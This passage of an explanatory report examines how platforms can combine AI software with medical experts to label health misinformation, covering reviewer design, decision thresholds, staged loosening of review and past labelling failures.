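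Experts can also make a good system worse by rejecting correct labels. Medical Economics describes *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override software even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained people such as doctors. Suppose the software has 99.9% specificity and produces 18,000 correct labels and 980 wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones would stop 882 wrong labels but also 900 correct ones. Precision would rise from 95% to more than 99%, but whether that justifies the delay and about 950 hours of doctors' time depends on which labels the reviewers stop.

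### Green's objection to oversight rules

Requiring human review may do harm even if the reviewers do their best. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable to the public without fixing it, and lets the agency and the software company shift the blame for errors to the employee who approved the decision.

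A platform could misuse doctors' reviews. Readers would reasonably trust a label marked "reviewed by a doctor", even if the doctor had spent only three minutes on it and approved 120 others that day. If the label turned out to be wrong, the platform could blame the doctor.

Green proposes that institutions should have to justify an algorithm before they use it, not that algorithms should decide alone. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. A private platform has no electorate to ask, but it could publish the same evidence and let regulators and outside researchers examine it before launch.

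The objection applies mainly to experts who approve labels one at a time, because Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a decision. Experts who check random samples instead produce evidence about whether the system works, which Green wants institutions to have.

### Helping reviewers to catch errors

One remedy is to have reviewers judge a claim before they see the software's verdict. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see an AI's suggestion either before or after making a diagnosis. Among doctors who also received explanations from a language model, the proportion who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI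 errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But across all cases, final accuracy did not differ between the two orders.

Another trial gives more reason for doubt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult an AI before or after working on a case themselves. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone.

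The AI in that trial was usually right, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. But in the queue of 67,000 posts the software is wrong 73% of the time, so reviewers who habitually deferred to it would usually be wrong too. Judging first therefore makes most sense where the software is weak or its accuracy is still unknown. It need not add much time. Doctors who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others.

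The software's verdict also has to be independent of the reviewer's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A labelling system can avoid this by storing its verdict before the reviewer writes anything. When the two verdicts differ, the reviewer can look at the evidence again.

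The platform could check whether reviewers are paying attention by adding draft labels it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many each reviewer rejects. Airports similarly use software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. If 5% of a reviewer's 120 daily drafts were planted, the platform would have 100 results in about 17 working days. A reviewer who rejected 90 of them would have a catch rate of about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 84% to 96%. The software must block any planted labels that reviewers approve.

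None of these trials tested whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert, but a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* shows why it might. For the first ten mammograms, 27 radiologists saw only correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of good drafts in a row may be just as unprepared for a bad one.

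Reviewers also need enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with an AI's help. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in about 7% of the assessments, with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. The researchers had too few such cases for a formal statistical test. Even so, platforms have reason to limit how many drafts a reviewer handles in an hour, and not to pay by the number approved.

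Finally, a reviewer must be able to overrule the software without a manager's permission. Clinicians in interviews cited by *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* regarded the ability to override an AI as a non-negotiable safety feature. A platform can check whether reviewers use that power by comparing their approval rates with the software's error rate. If 73 of every 100 draft labels are wrong and a reviewer approves 95, at least 68 of the approved labels are wrong.

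### Choosing reviewers and settling disagreements

A medical degree alone does not qualify someone to review every claim. Even dermatologists answered 29% of Chanda and colleagues' dermatology questions incorrectly before they saw the AI's answers. A pharmacist is a better choice for a claim about mixing two drugs, and an epidemiologist for a claim about what a study proves. The platform should match the reviewer to the claim and let reviewers decline claims outside their field.

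Medical students would be cheaper than doctors, and Nabożny and colleagues hope to train them to judge text as accurately as experienced doctors. But Xu and colleagues found that students deferred to AI more than doctors did. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 students, AI made 65 more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the students apparently could not tell whether its influence was good or bad. Students might be more useful for sorting posts than for approving labels.

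Reviewers should declare their financial interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. A cardiologist who takes fees from a company that makes statins should not judge posts about statins, and neither should one who sells an alternative. A doctor who helped to write a guideline may also be slow to accept that it is out of date, even if no money is involved. The platform may earn money from supplement adverts, so it should not be able to dismiss a reviewer for labelling them.

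Two reviewers can catch errors that one would miss. The platform can publish a label only if both approve it, or ask a third reviewer to decide when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of correct ones, and that their errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Wrong labels published | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 1% | 9.8% |
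| Two reviewers, with a third to break ties | 2.8% | 0.7% |

A third reviewer reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer, and is needed only when the first two disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the labels, each label needs 2.2 reviews on average. In practice the benefit will be smaller because doctors with similar training make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, two reviewers would both accept 3.7% of wrong labels, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Reviewers should therefore work separately, and ideally come from different fields.

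The platform should keep every verdict and the reasons for it, even after a third reviewer settles a disagreement. In *Medical Misinformation & Disinformation*, Nabożny describes a disagreement among experts over a passage on statins. One expert found most of it reliable but objected to the statement that doctors should prescribe these drugs only after diet and other treatments have failed. Guidelines require some patients to start immediately. If the platform recorded only the majority verdict, it would have to label the whole passage credible or non-credible. The expert's comment would let it correct the one sentence that could delay someone's treatment.

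Disagreement between experts can also be a reason to leave a post unlabelled. If two experts disagree because they interpret the post differently, a third expert's vote will not establish what its author meant.

### Dividing the work with fact-checkers and users

Medical experts do not have to do all the human work. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (July 2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers about combining their work with AI and community notes. The participants came from organisations operating in 41 countries, all of them members of an international network with common standards. They were interviewed between May and September 2025, when AI note writers were still new.

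The fact-checkers valued community notes for covering more posts than professionals can and for showing which claims were spreading. They also complained that notes arrive late, vary in quality and depend on unpaid volunteers, and one participant called notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many already used AI to transcribe recordings, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. They were willing to let it draft notes, but they had seen it cite sources that did not exist and get local context wrong, and they wanted a person to check notes before publication.

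Bozkurt and colleagues used these views to develop a model in which users flag posts and an AI system decides where to send them. Volunteers, with AI help, handle claims that need no expertise, such as an old photograph presented as new, and claims that professionals have already checked. Fact-checkers investigate claims that are highly contested, need expertise or could cause harm. Volunteers can also pass claims to the fact-checkers.

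Nobody has yet tested this system, and fact-checkers have a professional interest in it because it would keep them employed. Its experts are fact-checkers because it covers misinformation in general. For health posts, a platform could add a level of medical experts above them. A fact-checker would find the source of a cancer claim and contact the people involved, and an oncologist would then judge whether the evidence supported the label.

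The first step in the model, where AI decides which posts need an expert, is the riskiest. In the study of chatbots and medical emergencies, the software underestimated the urgency of about half the cases. If the AI made the same mistake when sorting posts, it could send a dangerous claim to volunteers as a minor one, and no doctor would see the claim unless a volunteer recognised the danger. Experts should therefore check a sample of the posts the AI classes as low-risk, as well as reviewing those it sends them.

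## Deciding which labels can go out before an expert sees them

For each post, a platform can use a short calculation to compare the risk that a wrong label does harm with the risk that a correct one arrives too late to help. It can then let software publish a label immediately only when waiting for an expert is the greater risk.

### A rule for acting first

The calculation needs four quantities. The probability that the post's claim is false is *p*. A wrong label does harm *L*, a false post does harm *D* while it waits for review, and the review itself costs *r*. If software publishes a label at once, it does harm only when the claim is true:

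expected cost of labelling at once = (1 − p) × L

If the platform waits, it pays for the review in every case, and a false post misleads readers in the meantime. Assume for now that the expert always reaches the right verdict:

expected cost of waiting = p × D + r

Labelling at once has the lower expected cost when:

p > (L − r) ÷ (L + D)

For a claim that spreads slowly and does little damage, such as that a tea shortens colds, a platform might set L at 10, D at 1 and r at 0.5. Software should then label the post before an expert sees it only if the claim is at least 86% likely to be false. For a post that tells people with diabetes to stop their insulin and is gaining thousands of views an hour, D might be 10, which lowers the threshold to about 48%. Software should label that post even if the claim is as likely to be true as false, because a few hours of delay could do as much harm as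 a wrong label.

The platform's third choice is to leave the post unlabelled and never review it. If a false post does total harm *M* when it never gets a label, a review is worthwhile only when p is greater than r ÷ (M − D). With M at 11 and D at 1, the threshold is 5%, so experts don't need to see posts that are very unlikely to be false. The idea of weighing errors against the drawbacks of declining to decide goes back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

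Estimates of the harms are judgements, and nobody has measured the harms on a common scale. But the formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of harms that a platform's standards imply. If every label on a slow-moving claim must have at least a 99% chance of being right, L has to be about 149 times D. The experiments on readers' beliefs don't justify such a ratio, because they found that a wrong label and a missed post do roughly equal damage. Harm to the post's author might justify it, as might the danger of discrediting urgent advice.

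### When experts err or the estimate is wrong

Experts make mistakes too, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose they approve a share *a* of wrong labels and reject a share *b* of correct ones. The threshold becomes:

p > [(1 − a)L − r] ÷ [(1 − a)L + D + b(M − D)]

The table keeps L at 10, r at 0.5 and M − D at 10.

| Experts' errors | Threshold for a slow claim (D = 1) | Threshold for a fast, dangerous claim (D = 10) |
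|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% |
| Approve 10% of wrong labels, reject 5% of correct ones | 81% | 44% |
| Approve 35% of wrong labels, reject 5% of correct ones | 75% | 35% |

Even if experts approve a third of the wrong labels they review, software needs a confidence of at least 75% to label a slow-spreading claim before an expert reviews it.

A bad estimate of p does more damage. If the software gives a slow claim a 95% chance of being false, the expected loss is 0.5 from labelling at once and 1.45 from waiting, so the rule is to label at once. If only 70% of such claims are really false, the expected loss is 3 from labelling at once and 1.2 from waiting. The platform expects labelling at once to be better than waiting by 0.95 per post, but it is actually worse by 1.8. Such overconfidence is likely because the posts that clear any threshold include a disproportionate number whose probability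 the software has overestimated. The platform should therefore take p from the results of its silent trial rather than from the model's stated confidence.

Applied to health posts, the rule gives four classes:

| Class of post | What readers see at first | What experts do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a claim that experts have judged | The approved label | Approve the verdict once, in advance |
| Posts on a medical topic, with no verdict | A neutral link to health information | Choose the linked pages in advance |
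| New, dangerous claims that are spreading fast | A provisional notice with safety advice | Review the post within hours |
| Contested, personal or newly studied questions | Nothing | Decide before any label appears |

### Copies of a claim that experts have judged

In claim matching, software searches a database of checked claims and picks the one closest in meaning to the post. If the fake doctor's video about four fruits that starve cancer cells reappears with a different face and voice, the software can attach the existing label, since further review would mainly add delay.

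The chance that the label is right, p, depends on both the verdict and the match. If the verdict is 99% likely to be right and the match 95%, p is about 94%, which is above the threshold for a slow claim. If the match is only 85% likely to be right, p is about 84% and the post should wait for expert review, however sure the experts were of the verdict.

A match can also cover the wrong part of a post. In an example from *o-MEGA* (2025), a study of ways to explain matches, a post about newly released Pfizer documents is paired with the fact-checked claim that the company's COVID-19 vaccine is 12% effective. The post also claims that Pfizer knew the vaccine harmed unborn babies, and a label copied from the fact-check would not address that more frightening allegation. The researchers had five people mark the words that justified each match, and discarded any post on which no majority agreed.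 The remaining 512 pairs probably exclude many of the matches that software would also find hard.

Researchers often score claim matching by whether the right fact-check appears among the first few results. This measure suits a tool for fact-checkers, who can ignore a bad suggestion. Software that publishes labels uses only the top result, so a platform has to measure how often that result is correct for its own posts.

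The most embarrassing error is labelling a matched post that quotes the claim in order to deny it. If an oncologist shares the fruit video with the comment "No fruit starves cancer cells", the software might put the warning on the correction. In the earlier example, 60,000 posts a day repeated common claims. If 3% of them were denials and the software labelled them all, it would publish 1,800 wrong labels a day. A second check, in which a language model decides whether the post asserts the claim, would reduce that to 180 if it caught nine in ten denials. Posts that quote, question or joke about a claim should go to a reviewer, and every stored verdict needs a date for an expert to review it again.

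### Neutral links with no verdict

A platform can add a link to a health service's page on blood pressure medicines under every post that mentions them, including the one about beetroot juice. The link does not call anything false, so it does little harm on an accurate post. If L is 0.3 and an expert review costs 0.5, the threshold is below zero, because checking a link would cost more than any mistake it prevented.

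The benefit is also small, because many readers will not open the link and will see no warning that the post is misleading. The wording should stay neutral, because general warnings about misinformation can make people doubt true posts.

A neutral link can stop being neutral when the page behind it changes. If a platform had linked every post about vaccines to the CDC's autism page, those links would have led readers to a page casting doubt on vaccine safety after the agency rewrote it in November 2025. A check of the labels alone would have missed the problem because the labels themselves would not have changed. Software should suspend a link as soon as its page changes, until an expert has read the new version.

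### New, dangerous claims that are spreading fast

These posts justify acting before review, but a platform first has to identify them. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking medical answers written by AI, uses a model to classify claims as worth checking or not, based on their popularity, the public's interest in the verdict, their likely effect on decisions or beliefs, and their relevance to current events. A claim about a celebrity's harmless vitamin habit could meet most of these criteria. The model's output is also only yes or no, so it cannot be used to rank posts in a queue.

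A post's potential for harm needs to be measured separately from its accuracy, because many false posts do little harm. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation using a model of how false information leads to harm. It classed 94 as substantively false or misleading, but found that only 46 had substantive potential for specific harms, such as damage to health or financial loss. At least 48 were therefore false or misleading but unlikely to do specific harm. The sample was not random and covered many subjects, so the proportions for health posts may be quite different.

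A platform could rank its queue with a simple score:

priority = p × expected views during the wait × harm per view ÷ minutes of expert time

Suppose a post telling people to stop insulin gets 1,000 views an hour, and one saying that vitamin D prevents colds gets 50,000. If each view of the insulin post does 100 times as much harm, and the other quantities are equal, the insulin post is twice as urgent. Doctors should set the harm values, because engineers may not know which medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly.

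For the most urgent posts, software can publish a provisional notice and call an expert at the same time. The platform then pays for a review either way, so r drops out of the comparison. Let *L′* be the harm a mistaken notice does before the expert removes it, and *s* the share of the delay's harm that the notice prevents. Publishing it is worthwhile when:

p > L′ ÷ (L′ + s × D)

With L′ at 2, D at 10 and a notice that prevents half the harm, the threshold is about 29%. But L′ grows with every hour the notice stays up. If no expert reviews the post for days and L′ reaches 10, the threshold rises to 67%. The notice should therefore expire if no expert has reviewed it by a deadline.

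A notice that says only "unverified" can mislead readers, so notices should give advice that holds whatever the experts conclude. Papanikou and colleagues report that several patients stopped taking their blood pressure drugs because of a rumour that the drugs cause cancer. A notice on that rumour could read, for example: "Experts are checking this claim. Do not stop a prescribed medicine without talking to a doctor or pharmacist."

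In July 2018 a post much like that rumour would have been partly true. Regulators in Europe and the United States announced recalls of valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, after finding that some batches contained a probable carcinogen. Software with no record of such a problem could easily have labelled an early post about it false, which would have hidden a real safety warning. The provisional notice would have been more accurate. The American regulator told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly was also dangerous.

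Even a well-worded notice would have cast some doubt on the recall, which is why an expert has to see the post within hours.

### Questions that should wait

A user in a kidney disease forum writes that a weight-loss injection has improved their test results, and cites a small trial published that week. No stored verdict fits this claim. The trial's findings may turn out to be wrong, and the user's results may have another cause. Waiting for an expert to review the label does little harm, since few people will see the post and it does not tell anyone to abandon treatment.

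The rule also assumes that an expert can settle the question, but experts often can't when a claim is contested or newly studied. In those cases, a review takes up a doctor's time without producing a verdict, so it may be best to leave the post unlabelled until the evidence improves.

Waiting is the wrong choice when a post with few readers suddenly gets many. Someone in a bipolar disorder forum might write that they feel better since giving up lithium, and that post could reasonably wait because it is a personal story. If an influencer then reads it to two million followers, the harm from delay is thousands of times greater. Software has to recalculate D as views rise and move such a post to the urgent queue.

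A platform also needs its own test of what counts as contested. Sellers of false cures will say that scientists disagree, and a government website can make a settled question look open, as the CDC's did. Experts should decide from the studies whether a question is open. A dispute between officials is a reason for the experts to review the studies again, but does not by itself change whether the question is open.

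### Letting software decline to answer

Software can hold back uncertain posts only if it can identify them. Researchers use two numbers to describe a system that may abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. A system that checks 1,000 claims, answers 600 and gets 12 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 2%. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the confidence scores are reliable.

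*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested a system that withholds low-confidence answers, using two collections of scientific and biomedical questions. The system breaks a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and a separate program judges whether sentences from the evidence support or contradict each one. The system labels the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and supported only if the evidence supports them all. If its confidence falls below a chosen threshold, it gives no answer. Six language models differed only modestly in accuracy, but withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors while still answering a moderate share of the questions. This suggests that, for a platform, deciding when to answer may matter more than choosing the best model.

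Their design would need changes before it could label posts. It penalizes supporting a false claim more than refuting a true one, and it does not penalize abstaining. On social media, refuting a true claim puts a wrong label on an accurate post, and abstaining on a false claim leaves it uncorrected.

Another weakness of the confidence score is that it comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence. For example, a post might say that a drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy. Studies may strongly support the effect on blood pressure, while a single sentence barely counts as contradicting the safety claim. The system would then refute the post with high confidence, based entirely on the evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure.

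Developers can also train a model to abstain, but this may not improve its decisions about when to do so. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers, not from more accurate decisions to abstain. A threshold outside the model is easier to adjust, and a platform needs to adjust it because the rule gives different thresholds for a cold remedy and for insulin.

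Without an outside check, models often answer when they should abstain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models given too little information tended to answer incorrectly rather than abstain, while small models sometimes abstained even when they had enough information.

The same paper points out that when a system passes a case on, it should be judged by the result of the whole process, including the decision of whoever handles the case next. A model that sends every hard post to doctors will have a very low error rate on the posts it labels itself. But if the doctors have no time to read the hard posts, the misinformation the model would have missed will sit unreviewed in a queue.

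A platform can set the threshold from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method in which people first establish the right answers for a *calibration set*, a sample kept for this purpose. Software then calculates the error rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target.

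Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 2%. Among 400 verdicts with at least 90% confidence, experts find four errors. That is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, so the 90% threshold fails. Among 300 verdicts with at least 95% confidence, they find one error, and the upper limit is about 1.6%, so the 95% threshold passes. The software may publish verdicts with at least 95% confidence and must send the rest to experts.

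That assurance lasts only while new posts resemble the calibration set. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), an analysis based on 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, reports that models' performance varies significantly between topics and languages. One detector was 80% accurate on monkeypox posts. If labels in a new outbreak were only that accurate, they would miss the 86% threshold for slow claims but still clear the 48% threshold for fast, dangerous ones. A platform could then reasonably keep issuing urgent notices but stop other automatic labels on the disease.

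### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a gradual handover from doctors to software in acne treatment. In October 2026, the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they go out. Physicians then check a sample each week (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, measures the stages in prescriptions rather than patients, and reports that severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

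The order of the stages makes sense for labels too, but each stage reviews far too few cases. If a physician found no errors among 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but a 4% error rate on 67,000 labels a day would mean 2,680 wrong labels. At that volume, the software would produce its first 100 labels in about two minutes, before any new rumours had appeared.

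Another Utah pilot has stricter conditions. Legion's software, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The software must also pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects certain dangers, such as suicidal thoughts or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Legion would pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, though the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.7%. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if the physicians see the software's decision first.

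For labels, a platform could use these stages, separately for each topic and language:

| Before a label appears | After it appears | Condition for moving to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| An expert approves every label | Ordinary appeals | At most one wrong draft in 300, judged without seeing the software's verdict |
| Software publishes only as many labels as experts can review that day | An expert reviews every label | At most four wrong labels in 1,000, spread over at least a month |
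| Software publishes every label above its threshold | Experts check 300 random labels a week | None; review returns if a trigger occurs |

If a check of 1,000 labels found four errors, we could reasonably believe that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong. At three minutes each, the 1,300 judgements take 65 hours. Repeating this for ten topics in five languages would take 3,250 hours, slightly less than reviewing every label for one day in the earlier example. Sampling over a month matters because 1,000 labels from one afternoon would show only how the software handles that afternoon's rumours.

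The comparison with prescribing fails in several ways. Nolla's software chooses from a fixed list of approved treatments, while people can post any claim they like. It collects a medical history from a patient who has signed up, but a labelling system usually sees only the post, and the author never agreed to take part. A bad prescription affects one patient, who may well come back and report a rash. A wrong verdict can spread to thousands of posts, and a reader who ignores good advice because of it may never find out. Acne also changes little from month to month, whereas people selling false cures will rewrite their posts until the labels stop.

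Utah's officials may not regard the later stages as real review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published on 24 November. Under the draft, "meaningful review" requires a clinician to evaluate each output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with enough time and information to judge it and the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, does not count. By that definition, only the first 100 acne patients get meaningful review. The draft would still allow systems without it, but only under a temporary agreement with regular audits. A platform in its final stage should likewise not describe labels that no expert has seen as "expert reviewed".

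The pilots also show that consulting experts is different from giving them power, and a medical panel that can only write to a platform's managers does not supervise its labels. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in a letter to suspend a pilot run by Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state acknowledged in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, and the pilot was still running in December.

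### When to bring review back

A platform should write down in advance what will end automatic publishing, because its managers will be reluctant to stop a system that saves money. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) offers a partial model. It requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agreed with its software, along with complaints, and to report any harm to patients that it learns of. If the company misses an obligation and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses. The state can also end it at any time, for any reason. The department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, usefully requires all the parties to sign any change to the company's safety protocol, so Nolla cannot loosen the stages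 alone.

For health labels, any of these events should restore expert approval:

- Experts find eight or more wrong labels in a weekly sample of 300.
- The software puts a wrong label on urgent, correct advice, such as a list of stroke symptoms.
- Engineers change the model, its instructions or its sources.
- A health agency behind a verdict changes its position, or two agencies contradict each other.
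- A new disease, drug or safety alert produces many posts unlike those in the calibration set.
- The share of posts on which the software abstains suddenly rises or falls.
- Experts miss the deadline for reviewing provisional notices.

The threshold of eight errors balances false alarms against missed problems. If 1% of labels are wrong, a weekly sample of 300 will contain about three errors on average, and eight or more in only about one week in 84. If the error rate has risen to 4%, the sample will reach the threshold about 91% of the time. A rise to 2% would usually go undetected in any one week, so the platform should also add up its results over several months.

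Each trigger should apply as narrowly as the problem allows. If agencies contradict each other over one vaccine, that is no reason to stop labelling fake cancer cures, but a new model affects every topic. The medical lead should be able to suspend publishing immediately, and the software should have to pass the earlier stages again before publishing resumes.

Once expert review is restored, most of the affected posts will go unlabelled until the experts find the fault, because no platform will have 560 doctors waiting to approve every label. The experts should begin with the claims ranked most harmful. Neutral links and labels on well-matched copies can continue if the fault does not affect them.

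## Finding and correcting wrong labels, and what the law requires

Platforms seldom publish lists of their own labelling mistakes. Authors, other users and outside researchers found most of the known mistakes. In the best-documented cases, the cause was a carelessly written keyword rule, a bad match or a disputed human judgement.

### Labels triggered by words

On Friday 26 June 2020, Twitter users noticed the label "Get the facts about COVID-19" on posts unrelated to the disease. According to The Week's *Twitter is now flagging the use of 'oxygen' and 'frequency'*, the label appeared on posts containing both words and linked to a page explaining that 5G phone signals were not causing the pandemic. One conspiracy theory held that the 5G frequency sucked oxygen out of the atmosphere, so the software was probably matching those words without checking what the post claimed. Users made a game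 of inventing sentences about things like scuba diving to see whether Twitter would label them.

Twitter admitted the mistake that afternoon, blamed its algorithm and apologised publicly the next day. Business Insider found the labels still there on Monday afternoon, so correction took at least three days, even though the error was visible to everyone on the platform and Twitter had admitted it. A spokeswoman told Gizmodo (2020) that Twitter had preferred to label too many posts, as a precaution. The label linked to accurate information and many of the users were joking, so most of them probably lost little. The same policy would be much harder to defend if the label called a doctor's advice false.

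TikTok's COVID-19 labels followed a similar rule for much longer. In *Learn the Facts About COVID-19*, Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou (2022) collected about 41,000 videos in May 2021 by searching for 26 pandemic-related hashtags. TikTok had put a warning label on 46% of them. It had labelled 99% of videos with the hashtag #coronavirus but only 10% of those with #mask, which suggests that software applied the labels based on hashtags rather than the videos' content. Of 143 English videos unrelated to COVID-19, 33 had a COVID-19 label.

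The researchers then judged 222 videos that were about COVID-19, and decided that a video needed a label only if it contained misinformation or other harmful content. Their counts give this breakdown:

| | TikTok labelled it | TikTok did not |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed a label | 20 | 17 |
| Video did not need one | 83 | 102 |

Only 20 of the 103 labelled videos needed a label, a precision of about 19%. TikTok had labelled 54% of the harmful videos and 45% of the harmless ones, so viewers could learn almost nothing from the label about whether a video was harmful. The World Health Organization had posted one of the harmless videos in March 2020 to warn young people that they could catch the virus, and it still had the label 14 months later. A video claiming that a burnt orange with brown sugar cures COVID-19 had no label.

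These figures make TikTok's system look somewhat worse than it was. The labels read "Learn the facts about COVID-19" or "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines", so they were closer to neutral links than to verdicts on a video's accuracy. One researcher judged most of the videos alone, after two researchers had judged a trial set of 50 with an agreement (kappa) of 0.67.

It is also unclear whether the labels reduced the videos' audiences. Labelled videos had a median of 4,900 likes, compared with 24,800 for unlabelled ones. But the median was 194,000 for videos with the general COVID-19 label and only 559 for those with the vaccine label, so differences in topic and popularity could explain the gap between labelled and unlabelled videos.

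### A fact-check copied to the wrong posts

On 15 June 2026 a Russian drone struck the roof of the cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery. Nataliia Shknieieva, who lives in Sydney, shared the news on Facebook and received a notice that a fact-checker had found her post false. Other Ukrainians in Australia had the same experience, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026).

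The notices were based on the news agency AFP's fact-check of three images. Two supposedly showed photographers setting up before the strike, and Russian propaganda channels used them to claim that Ukraine had staged it. The third, which many Ukrainian outlets had published in good faith, showed the cathedral in flames. Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026) reports that all three appeared to contain a watermark found in AI-generated or AI-edited images.

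Meta first restricted posts containing that third image, including one from the Kyiv Independent on 25 June. A warning about the picture was reasonable, but a "false information" label also cast doubt on the attack, which was real. The labels then spread to posts with authentic photographs. Facebook ranked these posts lower, stopped recommending them and in some cases cut off their authors' advertising income. Some users suspected that Meta was hiding evidence of a war crime. Meta blamed a technical error and removed the ratings.

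A health platform could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a clinic posts a correct measles warning with an AI-generated picture of a rash, and a fact-checker rates the picture fake. Software that copies the rating to every post with the picture, and then to posts about the same outbreak, would label the warning as false. A doctor who had approved the original rating would have made no mistake and would not know that the warning had been mislabelled.

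Making the software match fewer posts means it misses more posts that need a label. In May 2026, in a case about deceptive AI-generated content, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for copying ratings only to identical and nearly identical posts, which may be why the post in that case received no rating. Whenever a platform widens its matching, it needs to have people check a sample of the new matches as well as the verdicts.

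### When fact-checkers made the decision

On 2 November 2021 the medical journal *The BMJ* published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that had helped run the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A whistleblower had described poor research practices there. Eight days later Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, fact-checked the article, and readers began to have trouble sharing it.

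People who tried to share *The BMJ*'s article saw a message saying that fact-checkers had found it was "missing context". *Viral Suppression*, an account of the dispute, reports that managers of Facebook groups received a harsher message about "partly false information in your group". The journal objected that the fact-check identified no factual error, that it called *The BMJ* a "news blog" and that it had "hoax-alert" in its web address. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the editors called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" (The BMJ's *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*).

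Lead Stories had a serious argument. In *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, Miller (2021) wrote that the article's headline oversold the whistleblower and exaggerated the danger to the trial's results. Hundreds of posts had linked to the article, many by anti-vaccine activists who presented it as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. Facebook had created the "missing context" rating for this sort of content. In *Facebook troubles at the Ministry of Truth*, Cohen (2021) quotes Facebook's example of a video clip cut so that "I would support this candidate if…" becomes an endorsement.

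But an accurate article that other people misuse is different from an article that misleads. Facebook could have labelled the activists' posts that claimed fraud. A more careful label on the article itself could have supplied the missing context: "This investigation concerns a contractor that handled about 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants." From the label Facebook used, readers learned only that context was missing, and they had to open another page to find it.

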